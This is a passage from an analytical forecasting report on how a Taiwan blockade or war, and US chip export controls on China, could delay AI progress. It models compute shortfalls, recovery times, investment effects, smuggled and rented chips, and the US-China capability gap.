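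If the Middle East supplies a third of Taiwan's gas and gas generates half of its electricity, about 17% of Taiwan's electricity depends on the region's gas. This is close to the 16% that Ifri, a French research institute, attributes to Middle Eastern oil and gas. Tom's Hardware reported that the region supplied 37% of the fuel for Taiwan's grid, but that figure seems to describe the gas supply rather than all electricity. Treating it as the share of electricity at risk would overstate that share more than twofold.

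In March, Tom's Hardware ran a headline that the blockade was "days away from crippling" Taiwan's chip industry, although the same article said Taiwan had already secured gas until mid-May. Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages* compared Taiwan's 10–14 days of storage with about three weeks in Japan and 30–60 days in South Korea. Ifri says more than 80% of the helium Taiwan's chip industry needs comes from the Middle East, while Taipei Times (2026) gives Qatar's share as one-third. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley told Bloomberg that a disruption would not automatically halt chip production but could raise the cost of power and materials.

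Kim's view proved more accurate. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the closure removed 19% of the world's LNG exports and pushed Asian spot prices above $20 per million British thermal units. But Taiwan could still buy gas elsewhere. It also restarted two coal-fired generators, according to *Taiwan’s LNG security amid the Iran war* (chinarussiareport). In April, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) found that chip production was continuing.

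TSMC's sales rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $40.2 billion in the second and $46.7 billion in the third. In April the company expected sales to grow by more than 30% in 2026, and by October it expected 44% (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). Sales do not measure the number of chips, because they can also rise when prices go up or when expensive products make up a larger share. Still, a long stoppage would almost certainly have shown in these figures. The gas disruption was not brief, since in late August Fortune (2026) was still describing Qatar's efforts to get its gas out.

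Taiwan's eleven-day gas reserve would last longer if only part of the supply were cut off, so chip plants would not necessarily stop after eleven days. If Taiwan lost a third of its gas and replaced none of it, the reserve could fill the gap for 33 days, which would leave time to find other cargoes. In a complete blockade, it would last eleven days at normal use.

Even then, Taiwan would not lose all its power at once. Coal supplied 26.6% of its electricity in 2025, and CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts the coal reserve at 40 days. TSMC alone uses almost 10% of the island's electricity, so the government could try to keep TSMC's plants running on coal by cutting power to other users. But Oxford Economics estimates that all AI-related manufacturing takes more than 20% of the state power company's output. Meeting that demand would use about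 three-quarters of coal-fired generation at its 2025 level, leaving little for homes and hospitals. The grid would also have to stay stable enough for chipmaking.

The Hormuz crisis is better evidence about a quarantine than about a blockade. Chips are light and travel by air, so if China delayed gas tankers but let cargo flights continue, Taiwan might keep exporting chips at a higher cost. In a blockade, the Chinese military could stop both the replacement tankers and the flights. Taiwan plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10% in 2025 to 25% by 2029. This would protect it against another crisis in the Gulf but do little against a Chinese blockade, because American gas also arrives by sea.

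### Whether the United States or China would lose more

China also gets AI compute from Taiwan. Chinese companies use foreign accelerators, most of which TSMC makes, and chips they design themselves, which are made either by foreign foundries or in Chinese plants. American export controls already limit their access to foreign accelerators and foreign foundries. The proposed Chinese ban on foreign foundries would cover companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggests that regulators think some of them still use such foundries or would like to.

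China's own plants can partly replace Taiwan's. On the OECD's figures, China has a quarter of Taiwan's capacity below 20nm, but much of that may be too old to make leading accelerators. Plants need extreme-ultraviolet machines to make chips at 5nm and below, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell them to China. Chinese plants can make AI chips with older machines, but these chips cost more and perform worse.

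The share of China's new compute that comes from Taiwanese-made chips is too uncertain for a single figure, so a forecaster should try several values. Suppose the United States has 200 units of installed compute and buys 100 a year, while China has 40 and buys 20. After a normal year the totals are 300 and 60, and the American lead stays at five to one. If a year-long blockade instead stops 95% of American deliveries and half of China's, the United States ends the year with 205 units and China with 50, so the lead falls to 4.1 to one. After a second year of blockade, it falls to 3.5 to one.

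If China also lost 95% of its deliveries, the lead would stay at five to one. In this example, the blockade narrows the lead if China depends on Taiwan less than the United States does. China might still lose more than half of its deliveries, because its chip plants use foreign equipment and parts that other governments could withhold during a war.

The United States would almost certainly lose more chips than China, because it buys more. It would probably also lose a larger share of its new supply. American developers would still start with far more installed compute, so a blockade would have to last a long time for China to catch up. American companies could also find it harder to pay for replacements. Jacobs cites a 2022 industry report forecasting that the US economy would shrink by 11% if Taiwan's chip supply stopped.

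### How long replacement would take

Wei says a customer needs about five years to choose a chip technology, test it, prepare capacity and reach volume production. He was arguing that customers can't easily leave TSMC, so he had a reason to make the process sound slow. In an emergency, buyers would accept higher prices and more defective chips, and some could adapt their designs to processes that Samsung or Intel already run.

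Construction also takes years. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The second plant needs only about a year after its equipment arrives, but that excludes construction of the building, which was already finished. Companies rushing to replace Taiwan's chip production would also compete for ASML's limited supply of machines.

The times below are rough judgments of how long it would take to replace most of the lost supply after a long cut-off, assuming plants elsewhere can still get equipment and materials.

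| Step | Share in Taiwan | Nearest substitute | Estimated time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of AI processors | 85–95% | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel | 3–5 years, possibly longer |
| Advanced packaging | Around 90% or more | Intel now; Amkor in Arizona from 2027 | 1–3 years |
| Server assembly | Uncertain, but lower | Plants in Mexico and the United States | 6–12 months |

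## Turning a loss of chips into a delay in AI progress

During a blockade of Taiwan, developers would keep the chips they had installed but lose most of the growth in compute that a baseline forecast assumes. A forecaster can convert that loss into a delay by comparing the compute developers planned to have with the compute they would have, then working out how long growth would take to close the gap.

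### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose installed compute doubles every year, and so would grow from 1 unit to 4 in two years. A two-year blockade lets through only 10% of the 3 units that developers planned to add, which is plausible if Taiwan does about nine-tenths of advanced packaging. Developers end the two years with 1.3 units. If their compute then doubles every year again, it takes log<sub>2</sub>(4 / 1.3), or about 1.6 years, to reach 4 units.

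Compute is only part of AI progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, in a passage quoted in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation of a war. If algorithms keep improving on schedule during the blockade, AI capability falls only about 0.8 years behind. In general,

delay = *s* × ln(*C*<sub>planned</sub> / *C*<sub>actual</sub>) / ln *g*,

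where *s* is the share of progress that depends on compute and *g* is the factor by which compute normally grows in a year.

If researchers need ever more compute for their experiments, *s* is close to 1 and the delay is closer to 1.6 years. The delay would approach that figure gradually, because the installed chips can still run experiments. If algorithms improve each year by an amount proportional to the compute available for experiments, their quality rises over the two years from 1 to about 2.5 instead of 4. A milestone due at the end of the blockade arrives 1.4 years late, and one due two years after that arrives almost 1.6 years late.

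The result also depends on how deliveries restart. The table shows the delay in compute alone.

| After the blockade | Delay in reaching 4 units | Delay in reaching 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| Factories deliver as many chips as the original plan for those years | 0.7 years | 0.2 years |
| Installed compute doubles every year from 1.3 units | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Factories restart at their old size and follow the original plan two years late | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

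In the top row the delay fades because the chips lost during the blockade soon become a small part of a fast-growing total. That growth would require chipmakers to keep building and equipping factories throughout the blockade, which they could hardly do in Taiwan. The bottom row is more realistic if Taiwan's factories survive but nobody expands them.

Chips also wear out. If 5% of the installed chips failed each year and developers could not replace them, the 1.6-year delay would grow by about six weeks.

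### Actual growth in compute

AI compute has been growing faster than in the example. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity at 2.6 times a year in November 2026. The compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this growth is slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

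If compute grows 2.6 times a year, developers would have 6.8 units after two years. If they get only 10% of the planned additions, they would have 1.6 units, and catching up would take about 1.5 years. The faster growth makes the shortfall much larger but also closes it sooner, so the delay hardly changes.

Assuming that a fixed percentage of the plan survives is too optimistic for a long blockade, though. The plan grows every year, so the assumption implies that plants outside Taiwan expand just as quickly. It also caps the delay in the doubling example at log<sub>2</sub>(10), or 3.3 years, even if the blockade lasts for decades. It is safer to assume that plants elsewhere deliver a fixed number of chips each year. If that number is 10% of the first year's planned additions, a two-year blockade causes a delay of about 1.7 years at either growth rate.

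Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also thinks in terms of a fixed supply. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says that without Taiwan the industry might add 10 or 20 gigawatts of AI capacity a year from Intel and Samsung, instead of hundreds by the end of the decade. If "hundreds" means 200, the remaining supply would be 5–10% of the plan, but 50–100% of the roughly 20 gigawatts he expected the United States to add in 2026. Measured against current deliveries, the loss looks more like a pause in growth than a near-total stop, so a forecaster has to say which year's deliveries a percentage refers to.

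### A model fitted to past time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* offers a way to estimate the effect of compute from data, instead of assuming that it contributes half of progress. In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, so its growth rate is

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *ε* × (*g*<sub>C</sub> + *g*<sub>A</sub>),

where *g*<sub>C</sub> and *g*<sub>A</sub> are the growth rates of training compute and of algorithms. The term *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. After a time, algorithms grow at a rate

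*g*<sub>A</sub> = (*λ* / *β*) × *g*<sub>E</sub>,

where *g*<sub>E</sub> is the growth rate of compute for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate *g*, then

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *ε* × (1 + *λ* / *β*) × *g*.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon if *ε* stays constant. The paper infers that it does because the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025.

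If *ε* is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. The paper tests this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families, using 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark, that cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing each family a different starting level on each benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Adjusting for the Llama models, which Meta trained on the same amount of data regardless of size, raised this to 95%.

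This evidence is encouraging but limited. The Qwen horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the Llama horizons come from less careful tests than METR's usual ones. The line also levels off somewhat for the largest models. Other theories also predict a constant slope, and the paper does not present the result as decisive.

For its main forecast, the paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Compute grows close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these assumptions, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress happens during the slower period. If the levelling off in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

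These dates describe a lasting slowdown, in which each later milestone slips further behind, rather than a blockade. After a temporary blockade, the delay stops growing once compute returns to its old growth rate. Forecasters can still apply the method to a blockade with the paper's online tool, which converts any path for compute into a path for the time horizon. But the formula assumes that algorithms adjust immediately, so it will overstate the delay for the first year or so of a sudden stoppage.

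The paper, published in November 2025, assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated four. A tenfold increase takes 23 months at the paper's pace and 13 at Kokotajlo's. At the faster pace, more milestones would arrive before compute growth slows, so the predicted delays would be shorter.

The faster pace is also a problem for the model, because the horizon and compute stop growing in proportion if only the horizon speeds up. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that this may already have happened, at least at one company.

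Spending plans have risen too. In March 2026, Patel said Anthropic and OpenAI each had about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity. He expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, far above its initial plans, and OpenAI to reach slightly more. The slowdown in the paper's forecast could therefore start later than 2028, though one year of rapid growth is weak evidence about spending at the end of the decade. The 2033 date is outdated, but the method is still useful with newer inputs.

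### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of how long the chip industry would take to recover range from 20 months to 20 years. The shortest is for how long other companies would take to catch up with TSMC, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes it from another report. Several of the longer estimates come from Tom's Hardware and from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview with two chip policy specialists.

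| Estimate | What would take that long | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Other companies catching up with TSMC | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
| 3 years | Getting a new iPhone after one well-aimed missile | Tom's Hardware |
| At least 10 years | Regaining lost ground without Taiwan's engineers | ChinaTalk |
| About 15 years | World output recovering from early-2000s levels | ChinaTalk |
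| At least 20 years | The United States no longer needing chips from Taiwan or China | Tom's Hardware |

The estimates differ mostly because they are of different things. A competitor can match TSMC's technology in one factory and still be years from matching its output. Making the US self-sufficient in chips is much harder than restoring the world's supply, since factories in South Korea or Japan would serve AI developers just as well.

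The estimates also make different assumptions about whether Taiwan's engineers can still work. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association gave ChinaTalk the ten-year figure for a worst case in which other countries have no access to them. New factories would have to relearn how to get a high share of working chips from each wafer, and he thinks Taiwan's buildings are easier to replace than its workforce. Asked whether an airlift of TSMC's engineers would solve the problem, Patel said they would bring their knowledge, but rebuilding TSMC's capacity would still take a long time.

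Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think a large evacuation by boat is unlikely. The organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable staff correctly, and those staff would have to be willing to return if needed. They also doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, and consider quiet sabotage of important machines more credible. Sabotage may be unnecessary, since TSMC's chairman has said that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable (IntelliNews, *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*).

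The 15-year estimate seems too pessimistic for AI chips. ChinaTalk published it in 2022, before TSMC had started production in Arizona. By its own account TSMC made a little over half of the world's chips, so losing the company would not by itself cut world output to the level of the early 2000s. Factories elsewhere would also have to stop because they lacked Taiwanese materials. There is some risk of this, as Patel points out that chipmaking machines contain chips from Taiwan, although not the most advanced ones.

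The worked example can convert a recovery time into a delay in AI progress. Suppose plants outside Taiwan supply 0.1 units a year until recovery, and installed compute then doubles annually again. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, a 20-month recovery delays AI by about 1.4 years and a four-year recovery by about 3.5. If algorithmic progress is unaffected and contributes half of AI progress, the delays are 0.7 and 1.8 years. A 15-year recovery would give delays of 14 and 7 years under the two assumptions, but that calculation is unrealistic because replacement factories would open gradually rather than all at the end.

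If a war destroys Taiwan's factories, four years is a better starting point than either end of the three to five years estimated earlier for replacing most of the island's processor fabrication. If the factories survive a blockade and reopen, the length of the blockade matters more than how quickly anyone could replace them.

### How a war would affect investment

A war over Taiwan would also reduce the money available for AI. Fortune (2023) cites an estimate by Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a blockade alone would cost the world economy $2 trillion. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reports that losing Taiwan's chip industry could affect up to $1.6 trillion of US output, about 8% of the total, and do more damage than the 2008 financial crisis. ChinaTalk mentions a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 20% chip shortage lowered economic growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, but warns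 against scaling this up to estimate the effect of a complete loss, because some industries would have to shut down.

None of these estimates isolates investment in AI, which could fall much more than the economy. Developers depend on investors who expect large profits later, and cloud companies are less able than before to pay for construction out of their own earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

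Doubts about money can quickly affect compute. According to Patel, investors doubted in late 2025 that OpenAI could pay for all the computing capacity it had ordered. Shares in two of its suppliers, Oracle and CoreWeave, fell sharply, and for about four months companies refused to sign new deals with OpenAI. They started signing again once it had raised more money. Raising money might be much harder during a war.

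While a blockade keeps chips from buyers, cutting the buyers' budgets makes little further difference, so the effects of losing chips and losing money can't simply be added together. The loss of money matters more after the blockade ends. If a recession held the growth of compute to 50% a year instead of 100% for two years after the two-year blockade in the example, the delay in compute would rise from 1.6 years to about 2.4.

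A financial crisis could also slow AI even if no chips were lost. If a quarantine let chips leave Taiwan but frightened investors, two years of the same slow growth would set compute back by about ten months, a delay that a forecast based only on lost chips would miss.

A chip shortage would protect some AI companies, because existing chips would become more valuable. Patel reports that AI developers have paid as much as $2.40 an hour to rent an H100, an older Nvidia chip that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. In a blockade, data centre owners could probably charge even more. Their profits might persuade lenders to keep financing AI, though developers without long-term contracts would have to pay the higher prices.

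### Whether developers could avoid the delay

Samsung and Intel could make some of the missing chips. Nvidia has used Samsung before and, according to Patel, has moved a new AI chip there. But Nvidia would first have to get factory space that Samsung has promised to others. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip's design to Samsung's process, order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and reduce defects. Samsung could build enough new factories to replace TSMC's volume only after that.

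Packaging might be a bigger shortage than processors. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, not processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. South Korea could still supply memory, but extra processors from Samsung would help little until someone outside Taiwan could package them.

Older factories are another possible source of chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a model on older generations of chips could cost up to 10 or 20 times as much as on the newest ones. In the doubling example, a tenfold increase in cost would equal losing more than three years of growth in compute, so developers would use older chips mainly to supplement the modern ones they already have.

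AI companies could also outbid other buyers for the remaining chips. They can often pay more for a chip than phone makers, and Patel expects them to take a growing share of TSMC's newest generations from Apple. But if outbidding other buyers doubled AI companies' surviving supply from 10% to 20% of the plan, they would end the blockade with 1.6 units of compute instead of 1.3, and the delay would fall only from 1.6 years to 1.3.

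Buying or renting existing chips would help a leading developer much more. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. A laboratory that doubled its share during the blockade would have as much compute as if the world's stock had grown to 2.6 units, and would be only 0.6 years behind its plan. The government could also force such a transfer. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that Washington might give the leading developer its rivals' chips, multiplying its compute by 2.5. That would cut the delay to less than four months.

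A developer can gain from this only once, and the baseline may already include some of the gain. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so a forecaster may already expect its share to rise. Long contracts also limit how quickly chips can change hands. Patel says more than 98% of CoreWeave's compute is under contracts of over three years. Still, a forecast of the first AGI should use the compute of the leading developer, whose delay could be considerably shorter than the world's.

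AI might also keep improving through software alone. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* excludes this possibility because it treats compute as the only bottleneck. When an appendix adds human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same calculation, stopping compute growth entirely would lower it by about 90%. But this version counts only human researchers, and AI systems that did research themselves could add labour much faster than a company can hire.

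Better software gets more out of existing hardware. Patel says that an H100 can produce more and better text per hour with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times, though better chip designs may explain part of the difference. Researchers made these gains while their compute was growing, so the gains do not show how fast software would improve with a fixed stock of chips. AI systems doing research would also need chips, and would compete for them with training and paying customers. The effect of a blockade should shrink as AI systems do more of the research, but there is too little evidence to assume it would disappear.

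Governments could mobilise money and people, as the United States did for wartime research in the 1940s, but more money would not necessarily produce chips sooner. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that Taiwanese companies have already promised hundreds of billions of dollars to American chip and AI industries. Even with that money, new factories have to wait for machines and trained staff. A government could probably help more by ordering foundries to prioritise AI chips, speeding up permits and bringing engineers out of Taiwan.

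Governments could also keep building power stations and data centres during a blockade. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive has said that the current shortage is of chips, not power. If construction continued, developers could install new chips as soon as deliveries resumed, which would make a quick restart more likely.

A two-year blockade that leaves Taiwan's factories intact could plausibly delay the leading AI developers by six months to two years. The delay would be near the low end if the factories restart quickly and algorithmic progress is unharmed, or if a developer gains access to other companies' chips. It would be near the high end if the factories restart at their old capacity and algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. If the factories are destroyed, a delay of two to five years is more plausible. In either case, the delay would probably be in the lower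 part of the range if AI systems are doing most AI research by the time of the war, and in the upper part if there is a deep recession.

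## Estimating what chip export controls change

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, so forecasters have evidence about export controls that they lack for a blockade of Taiwan. That evidence is hard to interpret, though, because the US government has repeatedly reversed its rules and Chinese companies have found ways around them.

### Four years of rules and reversals

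On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions of its chips that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rules. According to a BIS summary, the agency dropped data-exchange speed as a criterion and added a limit on "performance density", roughly computing power per unit of chip area, to prevent further workarounds. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

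In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations, most of them in China, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. China responded by banning, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

The reversals came faster in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule. It also blocked exports of the H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July, after which Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

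In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals used in magnets and some chipmaking equipment. It widened the requirement in October, days after BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce. China suspended its October limits, and BIS (2025) suspended its ownership rule for a year, six weeks after issuing it.

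In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by switching licence applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to US customers.

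A US export licence did not guarantee that chips reached China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. But Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without explaining why.

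The same month, BIS restricted the renting of American chips. Since 2009 it had held that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres abroad to have a licence to supply Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of compute from American chips. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American.

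Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Operators that already supply more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

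China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted in restricting remote access to advanced chips (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Trump and Xi still met two days later, and the wider trade truce now runs to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks Beijing should hold off on rare-earth limits because bringing them back would destroy the truce.

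Taiwan, where most of these chips are made, is moving towards US-style export controls, though it does not yet treat unauthorised sales of AI chips to China as a crime. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported in June that officials were considering stricter controls. In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled list and make it a crime to ship them to China without permission (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). The planned penalties include five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The measure is likely to take effect, but Kung gave no starting date.

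### How a control reaches the best models

A control on new chips first reduces how much compute Chinese companies can add, without reducing what they have already installed. It then reduces how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve, and only later the quality of their best models.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and expects 200 next year, which it plans to divide into 60 for its largest training run, 60 for experiments and 80 for users. An export control leaves it with 130. The company can keep the training run at 60 and split the other 70 between experiments and users, giving each half of what it planned. Its next flagship model then comes out on time and scores as well as it would have without the control. The following generation is worse, because researchers have tested fewer ideas and the company has earned less from users.

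China shows signs of the middle stage. The startup Moonshot came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. But a shortage of servers limits a company's own service more than the spread of its models. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help them spread.

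The last stage may now be starting. The developer Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but the new rule could push it into 2027, according to an anonymous source in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Another source said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its compute abroad. Both sources are close to the companies and may have an interest in exaggerating the harm. GLM-5.5 was already late within days of the rule taking effect, before the licensing deadline, so the rule probably did not cause the first part of the delay.

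### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities buy some of them, and others pass through Southeast Asia. The paper also examines who owns one importer that has brought in $4.6 billion of chips. Such records can show that a route exists, but smugglers try to stay out of them, so the total smuggled is much harder to estimate.

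Renting was legal, so companies had less reason to hide it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The subsidiary could still rent them from someone else.

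ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that rented chips provided more than a third of all Chinese compute. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the rented share to be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

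Stockpiles delay a control's effect further. A company that expects a ban can buy chips early, and they keep working for years. The H200s in Hong Kong could also serve as a reserve if Beijing admits them. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would raise China's compute by around 13%, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of the country's current stock.

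### How far behind China is

The compute figures below come from a separate Carnegie Endowment (2026) study, Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Russian site ServerNews, and *China's Open-Weight Takeover* by the investment firm Wing VC. The Institute for Progress produced the estimates of China's stock and the American lead, and Epoch AI produced the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia.

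| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the world's AI compute, May 2025 | Almost three-quarters | Carnegie Endowment |
| American lead in training compute, 2026 | About 16 to 1 | Heffernan |
| China's AI compute, 2026 | Equivalent to 4.6 million H100s | ServerNews |
| China's AI compute, forecast for 2027 | Equivalent to 8.8 million H100s | ServerNews |
| Huawei's output of AI computing power | Under 4% of Nvidia's | ServerNews |
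| Chinese output of chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C, 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Wing VC |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | US $764 billion, China $102 billion | Heffernan |

Wing VC's output figure is a low estimate. It assumes that production is limited by high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make, rather than by processors. Even if each chip matched an H100, a year's output would be at most 6.5% of China's current stock. If the estimate is right, most of the growth forecast for 2027 would have to come from foreign chips or a large increase in memory production.

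China is much closer to the United States in AI capability than in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more".

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, those with published weights, lagged the best closed models by about three months on average. Some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed, so this estimate doesn't measure the US-China gap, although it is often cited that way.

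Governments have tested narrower skills. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models on cyber tasks. This is useful evidence about hacking ability, but it can't be converted into months of general progress. The gap was much smaller on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, where the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. People may be unable to tell two good answers apart even when the models that wrote them perform differently on hard technical tasks.

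All these comparisons use models that evaluators can access. If an American company keeps its best model private for months, its real lead is longer than the scores suggest.

### Why a small gap does not prove the controls failed

To judge the controls, a forecaster needs to compare the current gap between US and Chinese AI with the gap that would exist without the controls, which nobody can observe. If China would otherwise have caught up, a six-month US lead is a large effect. If China would have been six months behind anyway, the controls have achieved nothing so far.

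The compute gap suggests that something other than compute is keeping China close. If compute grows 2.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for capacity, a 16-to-1 lead equals 2.9 years of growth (ln 16 / ln 2.6). The Institute for Progress calculates that such a lead should put American models about 13 months ahead, but the observed gap is six and a half months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. If the Institute is right, export controls have slowed China's own progress, but Chinese developers have recovered about half of the lost time by learning from American models.

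The effect of export controls also depends on how many chips get around them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers trained recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China may not import. If he is right, those models are evidence of weak enforcement. They do not show that a developer can match American models without American chips, so they are not evidence that strict controls would be useless.

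The same lag in months also corresponds to a larger capability gap when AI improves faster. If Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months, their time horizon is about half as long when horizons double every seven months, and about a third as long when they double every four months.

None of this proves that the controls work, but the rental rule is a better test than the record so far. If BIS enforces the rule, American companies do no more than they do now to stop distillation, and the gap still hasn't widened by early 2028, that would be good evidence that compute matters less to Chinese developers than supporters of the controls believe.

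### A lead now or a stronger rival later

Supporters of controls argue that the next few years matter most. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the American debate over controls centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If such systems arrive soon, the country with more compute can run more of them, and a lead of several months could grow. 80,000 Hours adds that China is keeping up only with American help, so cutting off that help should slow it down.

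Critics reply that controls hand Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, who had an obvious commercial interest, made this case for years as Nvidia's chief executive. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, also defended the H200 sales as good for American technology. Orders that Nvidia loses can go to Huawei and fund its next designs, and China may end up with a chip supply that Washington can't restrict.

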